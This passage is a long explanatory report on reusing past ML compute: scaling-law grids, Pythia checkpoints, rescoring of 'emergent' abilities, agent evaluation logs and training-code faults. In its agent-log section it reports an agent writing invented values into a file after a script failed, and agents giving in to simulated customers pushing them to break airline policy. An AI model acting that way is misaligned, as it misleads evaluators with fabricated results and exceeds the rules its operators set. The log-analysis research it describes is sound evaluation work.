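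They also trained about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. Across four formulas, designs whose runs did not line up along fixed ratios predicted held-out losses better than a design with twelve fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons. This is strong evidence at a small scale. Nobody has repeated the experiment with models of billions of parameters, although the mathematics gives no reason to expect a different result.

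Runs at a single ratio of training text to model size show how fast the loss falls if the laboratory keeps to that ratio, since the merged formula has only three constants and the data determine all of them. These runs can't show whether another ratio would be better. An L-shaped design avoids this weakness by combining small models trained on a great deal of text with large models trained on very little.

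### Replaying finished runs

Researchers can also use released results in place of new training runs when they test methods for choosing experiments. The best-known early example is NAS-Bench-101, which a team mostly at Google published in 2019. Neural architecture search is the automatic search for good network designs, and testing a search method used to mean training every design it tried. The team trained all of the roughly 423,000 designs in a restricted family of small image-recognition networks. It trained each one three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of about 5 million runs and more than 100 years of time on Google's AI chips. A search method could then look up a network's recorded accuracy in a fraction of a second instead of training it, so researchers with a laptop could repeat a search hundreds of times to average out luck.

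The table contains one family of designs, trained on one set of tiny photographs. Anybody can look up the best entry, so developers can adjust a search method until it finds that entry quickly. Further improvements on the table then become increasingly weak evidence of how well a method works on other problems. The table also provides no information about designs outside the family, including the transformers behind today's language models.

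Scaling studies now use the same approach. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the StepFun team, built a benchmark of 65 test cases from published runs, including the Farseer grid and the StepFun sweep. Their algorithm is given a list of possible runs and the compute each needs, but not their results. It picks a run, receives the recorded loss, refits the formula and picks again. Each time, it chooses the run that would most reduce disagreement between plausible fits about the large models of interest, taking the run's compute into account.

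With a tenth of the total compute, the algorithm often predicted the large runs about as well as a fit to all the data. On the StepFun sweep, it used 1% of the compute to find good settings for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Each choice takes about 1.3 seconds. Comparing the methods with ten repetitions of every case would have taken too much compute with real training.

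The savings are hypothetical because all the runs had already been done. In a replay, the algorithm can choose only among configurations that an earlier team thought worth training. The Farseer grid covers a wide and sensible range, so even a careless choice from it is a fairly good experiment. A laboratory starting from nothing has to choose the range first, and a replay doesn't test that choice.

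### How many findings one grid can support

The Farseer grid has supported two findings well. Model size and training text interact, which the StepFun and Meta teams found by different methods and Meta confirmed with new runs. A small, well-chosen part of a grid is enough to fit a formula, as both the L-shaped fits and the replays showed. Analyses differ on which formula predicts best, with each of three papers reporting that its own does, and on whether the best number of tokens per parameter rises or falls.

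More papers on the same data won't settle these disputes because every analysis depends on the same choices about how the models were trained. The runs have the same 2,000-update warmup as the Step Law sweep. If batch sizes followed the Step Law formula, the warmup took up about a sixth of the shortest runs and 1% of the longest. If it made the short runs slightly worse, every formula fitted to the grid includes that damage as if it were an effect of limited text. The grid also has only one loss per configuration, so it can't show how much two identical runs would differ, which matters because the competing formulas are less than half a percentage point apart.

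The released results also become a weaker test as more people reuse them. They include seven runs far outside the grid, and both the replay study and Videau and colleagues score their predictions on those runs. If enough people propose formulas and keep those that do well on the same seven runs, the winning formula will partly reflect chance features of those runs, just as a search method can become good at NAS-Bench-101 and nothing else. It seems realistic to expect one good estimate of the loss surface and perhaps two or three conclusions about its shape from a grid that varies only size and text, though the number of papers can be much higher.

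New tests take a lot of compute because the runs have to be large. Videau and colleagues checked their formula with three large runs, each of which took about 10²² FLOP, three times as much as all the runs in the fit combined.

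## Saved checkpoints that many studies use: the Pythia models

A checkpoint contains the whole model, while a table of losses has only a few numbers from each run. Researchers can therefore use checkpoints later to study questions that nobody had in mind during training. One of the most reused collections of checkpoints is Pythia, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2023.

### What EleutherAI released

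*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each of these 16 runs processed about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, where a step is one update of the parameters on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints per run: the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step.

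Training one set of eight Pythia models took 136,070 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs, and the largest model used more than half of that. EleutherAI trained two sets, each of them twice, for a total of 544,280 hours. In the first version, some models used larger batches than others, the two largest had a different learning-rate schedule, and there were no checkpoints from the first 1,000 steps.

EleutherAI trained all the models in a set on the same text in the same order, and published a tool that reconstructs every batch. A researcher therefore knows that the checkpoint at step 50,000 has been trained on exactly the first 51.2 million sequences. She can compare the model's behaviour on that text with its behaviour on text that comes later in the training order. She can also compare a small model with a large one, knowing that any difference between them is not due to different training data.

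The two sets of models are relevant to the earlier example of the researcher who wanted to remove duplicate documents. Biderman and colleagues compared them and found no clear benefit from removing duplicates. The comparison is imperfect because the deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so training on it repeated about half of the data.

### Which questions needed retraining

In one of the original case studies, Biderman and colleagues tested in four steps whether a model is more likely to memorise text that appears late in training.

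1. They regenerated the training sequences, about 146 million of them, in the order the model had read them.
2. They gave the trained model the first 32 tokens of each sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model continued it with exactly the next 32 tokens.
3. They cut the list into groups of 512 sequences, in training order, and counted the memorised sequences in each group.
4. They compared these counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur when their average rate is constant.

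The counts from the 12-billion-parameter model fitted the Poisson distribution very closely. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation, so a developer can't prevent it by moving sensitive text to the beginning or end of training.

This test needed no training and took about 1% of the compute for the original run. The model had to process only 64 of every 2,048 tokens, and running a model takes about a third of the compute per token that training it does. For the largest model, the test took some 750 GPU-hours if the chips ran as efficiently as in training. Biderman and colleagues note that trying all reasonable prompt and continuation lengths would have taken about as much compute as retraining every model.

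The test is also less sensitive than it looks, because comparing distributions ignores the order of the groups. Suppose the average number of memorised sequences per group rises steadily from four at the start of training to six at the end. The variance of the counts would be only about 7% higher than that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean, which is hard to see on a plot.

A second case study used intermediate checkpoints to test whether models do better on arithmetic with numbers that are common in the training text. For the 12-billion-parameter model, given four worked examples, the gap in multiplication accuracy between the most and least frequent tenth of numbers grew from 13 percentage points at step 13,000 to 76 at the end of training. The final gap for the 160-million-parameter model was 9 points. These results are only correlational, and the checkpoints alone can't rule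 out that common numbers are also easier to multiply.

The third case study, on how different training text would have changed the models, did require new training. Biderman and colleagues resumed training four models from the checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, after replacing masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones. For one model they also repeated the experiment from 63 billion tokens before the end. On a test of whether models link occupations to the stereotypical gender, the bias fell at every size, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it reversed. From the published training times, I estimate that these partial reruns took about 4,600 GPU-hours, and that training the same four models from the start on altered text would have taken about 43,700.

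### What later studies found in the same checkpoints

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* returned to the question of memorisation a year later and reached a different answer. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) object to counting exact continuations as memorisation because a model can complete some sequences it has never read. They wanted to know how much training on a text improves a model's predictions of it. Earlier methods involved training a model many times, with and without the text.

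Lesci and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. They measured how much the model's predictions of a batch improved between a checkpoint saved before it was trained on the batch and one saved after, then subtracted the improvement over the same period on text it was never trained on. Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −2.60 to −2.50 on the batch and from −2.60 to −2.54 on the other text. The model would have improved by 0.06 anyway, so training on the batch accounts for the remaining 0.04.

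The method assumes that if the model had skipped the batch, its predictions of the batch would have improved at the same rate as its predictions of the unread text. This is plausible because EleutherAI had shuffled Pythia's training data at random, so chance decided which sequences went into which batch, as in a randomized experiment.

Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation is stronger and lasts longer in larger models, and that it depends considerably on the learning rate and on when the model reads the text. The two studies measure different things, so both results can be right. Lesci and colleagues' study is better evidence on whether order matters, because it compares how the model does on each batch with an estimate of how it would have done without training on that batch. The study needed only the models' predictions on a small sample of text.

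*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the checkpoints to find a problem in how researchers date the appearance of abilities. After "The keys to the cabinet", the billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000 scores "is" above "are". A model's readout, or head, converts its internal state into token scores. When He and colleagues applied the final checkpoint's readout to the internal state from step 1,000, "are" scored higher. The early model's internal state already contained the information, but its readout could not yet turn it into the right scores.

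One study analysed 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models and from OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In Pythia, the readout reorganised between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Researchers who use a model's answers to date when it gained an ability may therefore be dating the change in the readout instead.

The checkpoints could not show whether the readout's learning speed caused the delay, so He and colleagues trained four models of 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's text, in Pythia's order. Raising only the readout's learning rate closed the gap sooner and hardly changed the final loss. The four runs took an estimated 21 GPU-hours, using the usual rule of thumb and assuming a sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Training the three Pythia models in the study had taken 39,360 GPU-hours. The causal evidence comes from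 one run per setting with very small models, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in bigger models.

Some studies need very little hardware. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) analysed 51 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model on an Apple computer. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) used Pythia because it allows "fine-grained temporal analysis without re-training".

### What fifty runs show about conclusions from one

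Each Pythia model comes from a single run, which depends on its random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the shuffling of the text. Biderman and colleagues decided against several seeds because 25 of them would have cost about $10 million. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues avoided most of that cost by repeating only small models. They trained nine more seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 45 new runs and about 7,000 new checkpoints.

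Most results that average over many questions were similar across runs of the same size. The models reached similar accuracy and went through the same phases of learning at about the same steps. Their individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Between runs of the same size, κ settled at about 0.5. One run can therefore support a claim about how accurate a 160-million-parameter model is, but not about which questions it gets right.

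Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size, had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Anyone who had trained only one of those seeds could have concluded that something goes wrong at 410 million parameters. None of the 40 smaller runs failed in this way, so instability may become more common with size, but two failures are too few to establish that. Nobody has trained the larger Pythia models with other seeds to find out.

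van der Wal and colleagues also looked for early warnings in statistics of the parameters, such as their average size. The failing runs began to look unusual well before their accuracy fell. However, reliable predictions of final performance needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Stopping a bad run at that point would save only 16% of its compute.

The 45 runs probably took between 37,000 and 46,000 A100-hours, or about a third of the time for one original set. At the original speeds, nine repetitions of the three larger sizes would take 36,720 hours, and each run at the two smaller sizes should take less than the 510 hours of the 70-million-parameter model. The release also includes six extra runs at 160 million parameters that vary only the text order or only the starting parameters, which would add about 6,000 hours.

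Researchers can now check their results against other seeds without training more models. *The Ignition Index* (2026) reports that its measure of sudden changes inside a model jumped by 67% at step 256 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia and showed no significant jump in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. That difference could come from model size or from chance variation in a single run. Measuring the nine other seeds of the smaller model could show whether its jump is typical. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) already uses the new seeds to compare two runs at each of five sizes and 29 training steps.

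### What the checkpoints can't show

Pythia's models are weak by current standards. The largest answers 22% of the four-choice logical reasoning questions in LogiQA correctly, which is no better than guessing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) excluded the Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed so poorly. Researchers can't use the suite to study when models learn an ability if none of the Pythia models acquire it. The models were also trained only to predict text, without the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

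Researchers can study only what EleutherAI saved. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model and notes that none exists between steps 256 and 512. The early period that He and colleagues identified contains only two saved steps, 512 and 1,000. EleutherAI also didn't save gradients, the direction in which each batch pushed the parameters. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the difference between neighbouring checkpoints as a substitute, but most of those differences combine the effects of 1,000 steps.

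Mistakes in reused files can also carry over into new studies. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) found two defects in the released Pythia material and reported them to the maintainers. As a precaution, it checks that no two saved steps in a model's repository contain identical files.

Questions about causes usually need new training runs, unless the original training happened to randomise the cause, as it did with the position of a text in Lesci's study. That method can't measure the effects of anything EleutherAI held constant, including the batch size and the kind of text. New runs can still need little compute if they start from a saved checkpoint, as in the pronoun experiment.

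### Newer open releases

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on a later model family, covers models much closer to current practice. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in its main stage, about twenty times as many as Pythia. A second stage of roughly 100 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code, raised its mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 42 checkpoints from the model's three stages, twelve of them from the second. Outsiders can use these to find out when the score improved. To learn which part of the new text caused the improvement, they would have to repeat the second stage, but they could start from the end of the first and use about a sixtieth of the original compute.

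*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers released checkpoints from every major training stage, including the instruction training and reinforcement learning that Pythia lacks. They also released the code and the data mixtures. Researchers could use the checkpoints to trace, for example, whether a behavior of the finished assistant first appeared while the model was learning to predict text or during reinforcement learning.

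Marin, an open laboratory that began at Stanford, also publishes its working records. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), it logs the settings, code versions, datasets and measurements of every step, and releases failures along with successes. Outsiders can therefore study the decisions behind a model, including those that led to training faults. Marin's two main models are less useful for studying the effect of size. Marin explains that the 32-billion-parameter model reused the recipe of the 8-billion-parameter one and then added new data, so a difference between them could come from size or data.

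Researchers can test whether a finding holds outside Pythia by checking it in other open model families. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* compares the order in which skills appear in nine models from four families. A pattern that appears in all of them is unlikely to depend on one laboratory's training recipe, but differences between families are hard to explain because the data, design and settings all differ at once.

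### How much reuse the original compute bought

As one estimate of reuse, the table shows how much training each of seven studies above would have needed if Pythia had not existed. It uses the training times that Biderman and colleagues published.

| Study | Pythia models used (parameters) | A100-hours to train them |
|---|---|---|
| *Mode Dynamics* | 70M | 510 |
| *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* | 1.4B | 7,120 |
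| *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B | 8,910 |
| *The Ignition Index* | 410M, 1.4B | 9,660 |
| Lesci and colleagues | 6.9B and others | at least 33,500 |
| He and colleagues | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | 39,360 |
| *What do Language Models Learn and When?* | 410M, 1.4B, 12B | 81,960 |

Together these studies would have needed about 181,000 A100-hours, a third of all the compute EleutherAI used, including the discarded first version. At their average of about 26,000 hours, 21 such studies would equal that total.

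The number of studies that have used the models is much less certain. The software company UPDF lists 1,679 citations for Biderman and colleagues, but many papers cite Pythia without using it. If 5% to 25% of the citing papers analysed the models, that makes 84 to 420 studies, and each A100-hour of original training has replaced 4 to 20 hours of new training. Using the median study in the table instead of the average gives a range of about 1.5 to 7.5 hours.

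These figures overstate the compute saved. Few academic groups could have used 26,000 GPU-hours on one paper, so without Pythia most of these studies would not have happened or would have used much smaller models. The seven studies are also not a random sample, and the 5% to 25% is a guess. Reading a sample of the citing papers would give a better estimate.

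## Stored model outputs scored and read again

Some studies use answers that models have already given, so they need even less compute than studies of checkpoints, which require running the model again. Researchers can score old answers by a different rule, or read the record of how an AI agent reached them.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As model size increases, scores stay near the level of random guessing and then rise steeply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that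 the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a laboratory can't use small training runs to find out which of these abilities a large model will have.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed instead that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score gives credit only if all five are right, which happens with probability p⁵.

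| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.59 |

The average rises by half a digit from each row to the next, but the exact-match score rises by 0.05 at the first step and 0.26 at the last. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned to add.

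Short tests make the jump look even sharper. When p is 0.3, a model gets about one answer in 400 exactly right, roughly 240 times the rate expected from typing random digits. On a 100-question test, it would still score zero nearly four times in five.

Multiple-choice scores can also jump when a model's probabilities change only slightly. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the correct one rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the mark for that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from about 0.30 to 0.20 (lower is better).

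### Scoring the same answers twice

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had to collect their own answers to test the idea on GPT-3. They asked four models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With exact match, the score for four- and five-digit answers rose sharply with model size. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer, and found that the models improved steadily with size. Using extra test questions, they also found that even the smallest model beat chance, and that accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional digit, as the formula predicts.

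"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reanalysed published results from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 main scoring rules produced any sudden jumps. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two rules, exact match and the multiple-choice grade. That percentage would also be high if most tasks used those two rules, so it isn't strong evidence by itself that the scoring rules cause the jumps.

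The LaMDA results are better evidence, because BIG-Bench had made the models' outputs available. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the same outputs with the Brier score.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that the choice of scoring rule seems to have created some of the reported sudden jumps in ability, though it doesn't claim that sudden abilities are impossible. The only models trained for the paper were small image networks, which showed that a strict enough scoring rule can produce sudden jumps in image models too. The paper also points out that a search through enough tasks, scoring rules and model families will turn up some jumps by chance. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, although its own figures (220 tasks, 40 rules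 and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

### Replies to the rescoring

Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact match could hide gradual gains, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss improved with model size while the scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require long answers that one wrong token could spoil. The threshold in the multiple-choice grade explains those jumps, at least for LaMDA.

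In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) criticise the use of edit distance to score arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9,724 and the model writes 2,724, the edit distance is one token but the answer is wrong by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to decide whether a model can do arithmetic. It matters less for forecasting, because researchers can extrapolate a steadily improving measure and then calculate when exact answers will become common.

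They also object to the cutoff of 100 used to count jumps on BIG-Bench. The emergence score is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the median change between neighbouring model sizes. Four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task have an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would call that a jump.

Scores on some tasks still jump under scoring rules that give partial credit. French-to-English translation is a common but weak example, because it is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU itself dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

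New training runs provide stronger replies, and Berti and colleagues describe three sets of them. In one, Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still found jumps on two knowledge tests when they scored the results with the Brier score and with the probability of the correct option. They concluded that abilities appear once the training loss reaches "a certain tipping point" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). In another, Gu and colleagues mixed a small collection of invented biographies into web text and found sudden changes in the loss itself, both as the model grew and as the share of biographies rose.

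Zhao and colleagues (2026) think that both sides are partly right. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition. Near the critical size, runs that differed only in random seed fell into two groups, one that learned the task and one that failed, but the probability of success rose smoothly with size. A researcher with one run per size may therefore see either a jump or a smooth curve, depending on luck. The two groups also appeared under a continuous score when the team continued training two existing language models with 80 seeds. Old outputs could hardly have shown this, because laboratories seldom train a large model more than once.

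Sun and Wang (2025) did no new runs and analysed published scores for 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve tests. But pooling thousands of models with different training data and recipes would smooth over real jumps if they happened at different sizes in different model families.

The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested. The rescoring showed that some of the 2022 evidence came from the choice of metric. But it couldn't rule out abrupt changes during training, and the newer runs suggest that these happen under some conditions.

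### Reading the logs of AI agents

An agent may take hundreds of actions before it gives an answer, so a pass-or-fail score leaves out even more than an exact-match score does. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents using nine models 21,730 times on tasks from nine benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, and the team released all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens.

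They then used a language model to examine 2,184 of the transcripts, about a tenth of the total, from four benchmarks. On a web research benchmark, they found eight cases in which an agent had come across the official answer online, either in the benchmark's dataset or in a paper. Some of these agents recognized the answer but didn't use it, which a score can't show either. On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research, one agent failed to run a script and wrote invented values into the file instead.

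Other logs contained mistakes that would be expensive outside a test. In an airline booking task, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. The benchmark scores this as zero, the same as simply failing to find a flight.

The most serious discovery was that the agent used for the airline benchmark, TAU-bench, had shown the model some solved examples from the test. Kapoor and colleagues had taken this agent from the official code repository, and it shows the model a few solved examples before each task. They had already spent about $1,000 on the runs with this agent and had to drop the results from their comparison of scores.

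In the logs, agents that recovered from an error partway through a task succeeded about 1.5 to 3 times as often as those that didn't, depending on the benchmark. This may only mean that errors are easier to recover from on easier tasks. To find out whether correcting an error leads to success, researchers would have to save the state of the agent and its environment at the point of failure, fix the error, and run the rest again. Kapoor and colleagues say this was beyond their compute budget.

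### Half the tasks in a benchmark were faulty

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined the airline benchmark using logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and especially for tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones, since this is often a sign of a faulty task. They used these tasks to write criteria for faulty tasks, had language models apply the criteria, and checked each question by hand.

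Twenty-five of the 50 tasks had errors. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database or the grading.

The benchmark's usual measure is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five, averaged over the tasks. This average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when Kirgis and colleagues left out the faulty tasks. That implies an average of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so those tasks measured almost nothing about the agents. The search for faults started from tasks with very low scores, so it was more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. The result is still fairly solid, since people checked the tasks and another team had independently found many of the same errors.

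Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to measure how often agents give in when a simulated customer pushes them to break the airline's rules, which the benchmark doesn't score. In the 13 sound tasks with such a customer, GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the two had about the same overall score.

### How language models read thousands of logs

Some of the work needs no language model. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends starting with counts, such as the number of messages or tokens in each transcript, and searching for fixed phrases such as "permission denied" or "I cannot help with". An ordinary computer can do both almost instantly.

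When a behaviour has no fixed wording, researchers write a rubric, a set of rules for deciding whether a transcript contains it. Kirgis and colleagues advise starting with a broad question, reading some transcripts, and narrowing the question until the rules settle the difficult cases. Kapoor's rubric for misused tools on the web benchmark, for example, flags a transcript if the agent repeats a failed action unchanged at least twice in a row. A language model then applies the rubric to every transcript. Finally, people label a sample that they didn't use to write the rules and compare their labels with the model's.

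Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the behaviour, and recall is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the model flags. Kapoor and colleagues checked 116 flagged transcripts across three rubrics and found precisions of 0.87, 0.94 and 1.00. The 1.00 came from only 31 transcripts, so the true error rate could still be as high as 9%. They didn't measure recall, because that would mean reading long transcripts the model hadn't flagged.

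How much these errors matter depends on the question. For rare events, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise missing as few cases as possible, since people can easily check the transcripts that the model flags. If there were 20 such cases, a model with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 would find 18 of them and raise 12 false alarms. That is accurate enough for a list that people will check, but not for a published count.

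### What the reading costs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs is cheaper than running more tests. An agent's model has to process the growing conversation again at every step, while a reader needs to go through it only a few times. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, its model processes 420,000 tokens in total, while one reading of the finished transcript takes 40,000. The difference in compute is smaller if the agent's provider caches its processing of the repeated text.

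GPT-5, which Kapoor and colleagues used as a reader, cost $1.25 per million input tokens at the prices published with the leaderboard. Using it to read all 2.5 billion tokens of the real logs once would cost roughly $3,100, or 8% of what the original runs cost. This estimate is probably too high because the logged calls repeat much of the same text, although it leaves out the reader's output.

The total depends much more on which model reads the logs and how many questions it answers. Twelve separate passes by GPT-5, or a single pass by Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million tokens, would cost about $37,500, nearly as much as the runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash could do one pass for $250, but nobody has shown that it reads as accurately. Reading logs at this scale needs no experiment compute but can use a lot of inference compute.

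### Which records to keep

Neither reanalysis would have been possible from the scores alone. A model that scores 3% on five-digit sums might get each digit right half the time, or it might get 3% of the sums right and guess every digit of the rest. The first model would average 2.5 correct digits per answer and the second about 0.6, but calculating those averages requires the written answers. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore LaMDA but not PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, because those models' outputs were private.

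To decide whether an agent cheated, a reader needs to know the rules it was given as well as its actions. To find a grading error, the reader needs the official answer and the grader's decision. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend recording the full instructions, the tools, every action and error message, the grading, and any reasoning the model writes out.

All the leaderboard's logs take up about 10 gigabytes, at roughly four characters per token, so storage isn't an obstacle to sharing them. Developers' reasons for keeping logs private include trade secrets, users' privacy, and the risk that test answers will end up in later models' training text. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators restricted access.

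Rerunning tests later is a poor substitute for keeping the outputs, because the hosted model may have changed. When DeepSeek released a new version of R1, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old name the same day, so anyone who repeated an evaluation through that service afterwards was testing a different model.

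## Finding faults in training code and failed runs

Logs and code also contain evidence of faults in training, some of which spoil runs for years before anyone corrects them. In October 2024, developers of two widely used training libraries corrected a mistake in how their code averaged the loss.

### The gradient-accumulation fault

Before each update, training calculates the gradient of the average loss over a batch of text. A large batch often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so gradient accumulation splits it into mini-batches, processes them one after another, and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters. In the example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four mini-batches of 8 texts should have the same effect as one batch of 32.

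The libraries calculated the mean loss of each mini-batch and then averaged those means. Suppose one mini-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 3.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0. The true mean loss is (30 + 180) / 100 = 2.1, but the average of the two means is 2.5. The update is wrong too, because the 10 tokens get half the weight, so each counts nine times as much as a token in the longer mini-batch.

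One researcher noticed the problem in 2021, but it remained in the libraries for three more years. Another, Benjamin Marie, came across it in October 2024, and Unsloth, which makes software for adapting existing language models, looked for the cause. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) describes how the developers trained with a total batch of 16 texts, split into mini-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. All five settings should have given the same loss, but finer splits gave a higher loss.

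Unsloth removed the division by the number of tokens and trained on the plain sum of the losses. The curves for all the settings then matched, so the mistake had to be in the division. Rounding errors from adding up many small numbers had been a popular explanation, but researchers had found before this test that more precise arithmetic made no difference.

Unsloth doesn't say how much compute it used, but the runs probably took a few GPU-hours at most, since its free notebook for the corrected code fine-tunes models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Anyone could have tested for the fault with less compute and no parameter updates by calculating the loss of the same 16 texts with and without splitting them into smaller batches, then comparing the two numbers.

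Unsloth also claims in its post to prove that the fault always raises the loss. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, so shorter texts have a higher loss per token. If the 10 tokens in the example had a mean loss of 2.0 and the 90 tokens had 3.0, the true mean would be 2.9 and the faulty one would still be 2.5. Someone watching only for suspiciously high losses could miss the fault.

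The post's claim that the fault affects everyone's training is also too broad. The error disappears when every mini-batch has the same number of tokens, and labs training a model from scratch usually fill every sequence to a fixed length, as EleutherAI did with Pythia. The fault matters more in fine-tuning, where an existing model learns from examples of very different lengths. Unsloth measured how much the fault changed the trained weights, but not whether it made the models worse.

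Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains how the mistake got into Transformers, the company's library for running and training language models. Each model's default loss function received one mini-batch at a time and had no information about the others. The corrected function receives the token count for the whole batch and divides the summed loss by it. Hugging Face says it shipped the fix in less than 24 hours. The optimizer fault in the Chinchilla fit also came from using an average instead of a sum, and it also produced no error message.

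### The loss spikes in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

Any programmer with one GPU could reproduce the accumulation fault. Other faults appear only in large runs, and outsiders can follow the diagnosis only when a laboratory publishes its records. Meta published its records in 2022 for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters. Hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When the loss rose sharply, they restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate.

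Hardware failures now need less attention. Marin started training its 32-billion-parameter model on chips that Google could take back at any time, and Google describes recovery from these interruptions as nearly automatic. The trouble came from the model itself, whose loss kept jumping up and falling back, much more often than in the 8-billion-parameter model. Trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly.

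Marin had published the loss curve, and some outsiders thought the run was doomed while others thought the spikes were acceptable. The second view seemed more plausible from the logs, since the loss recovered quickly after each spike and was well below that of the 8-billion-parameter model at the same compute. The team kept training.

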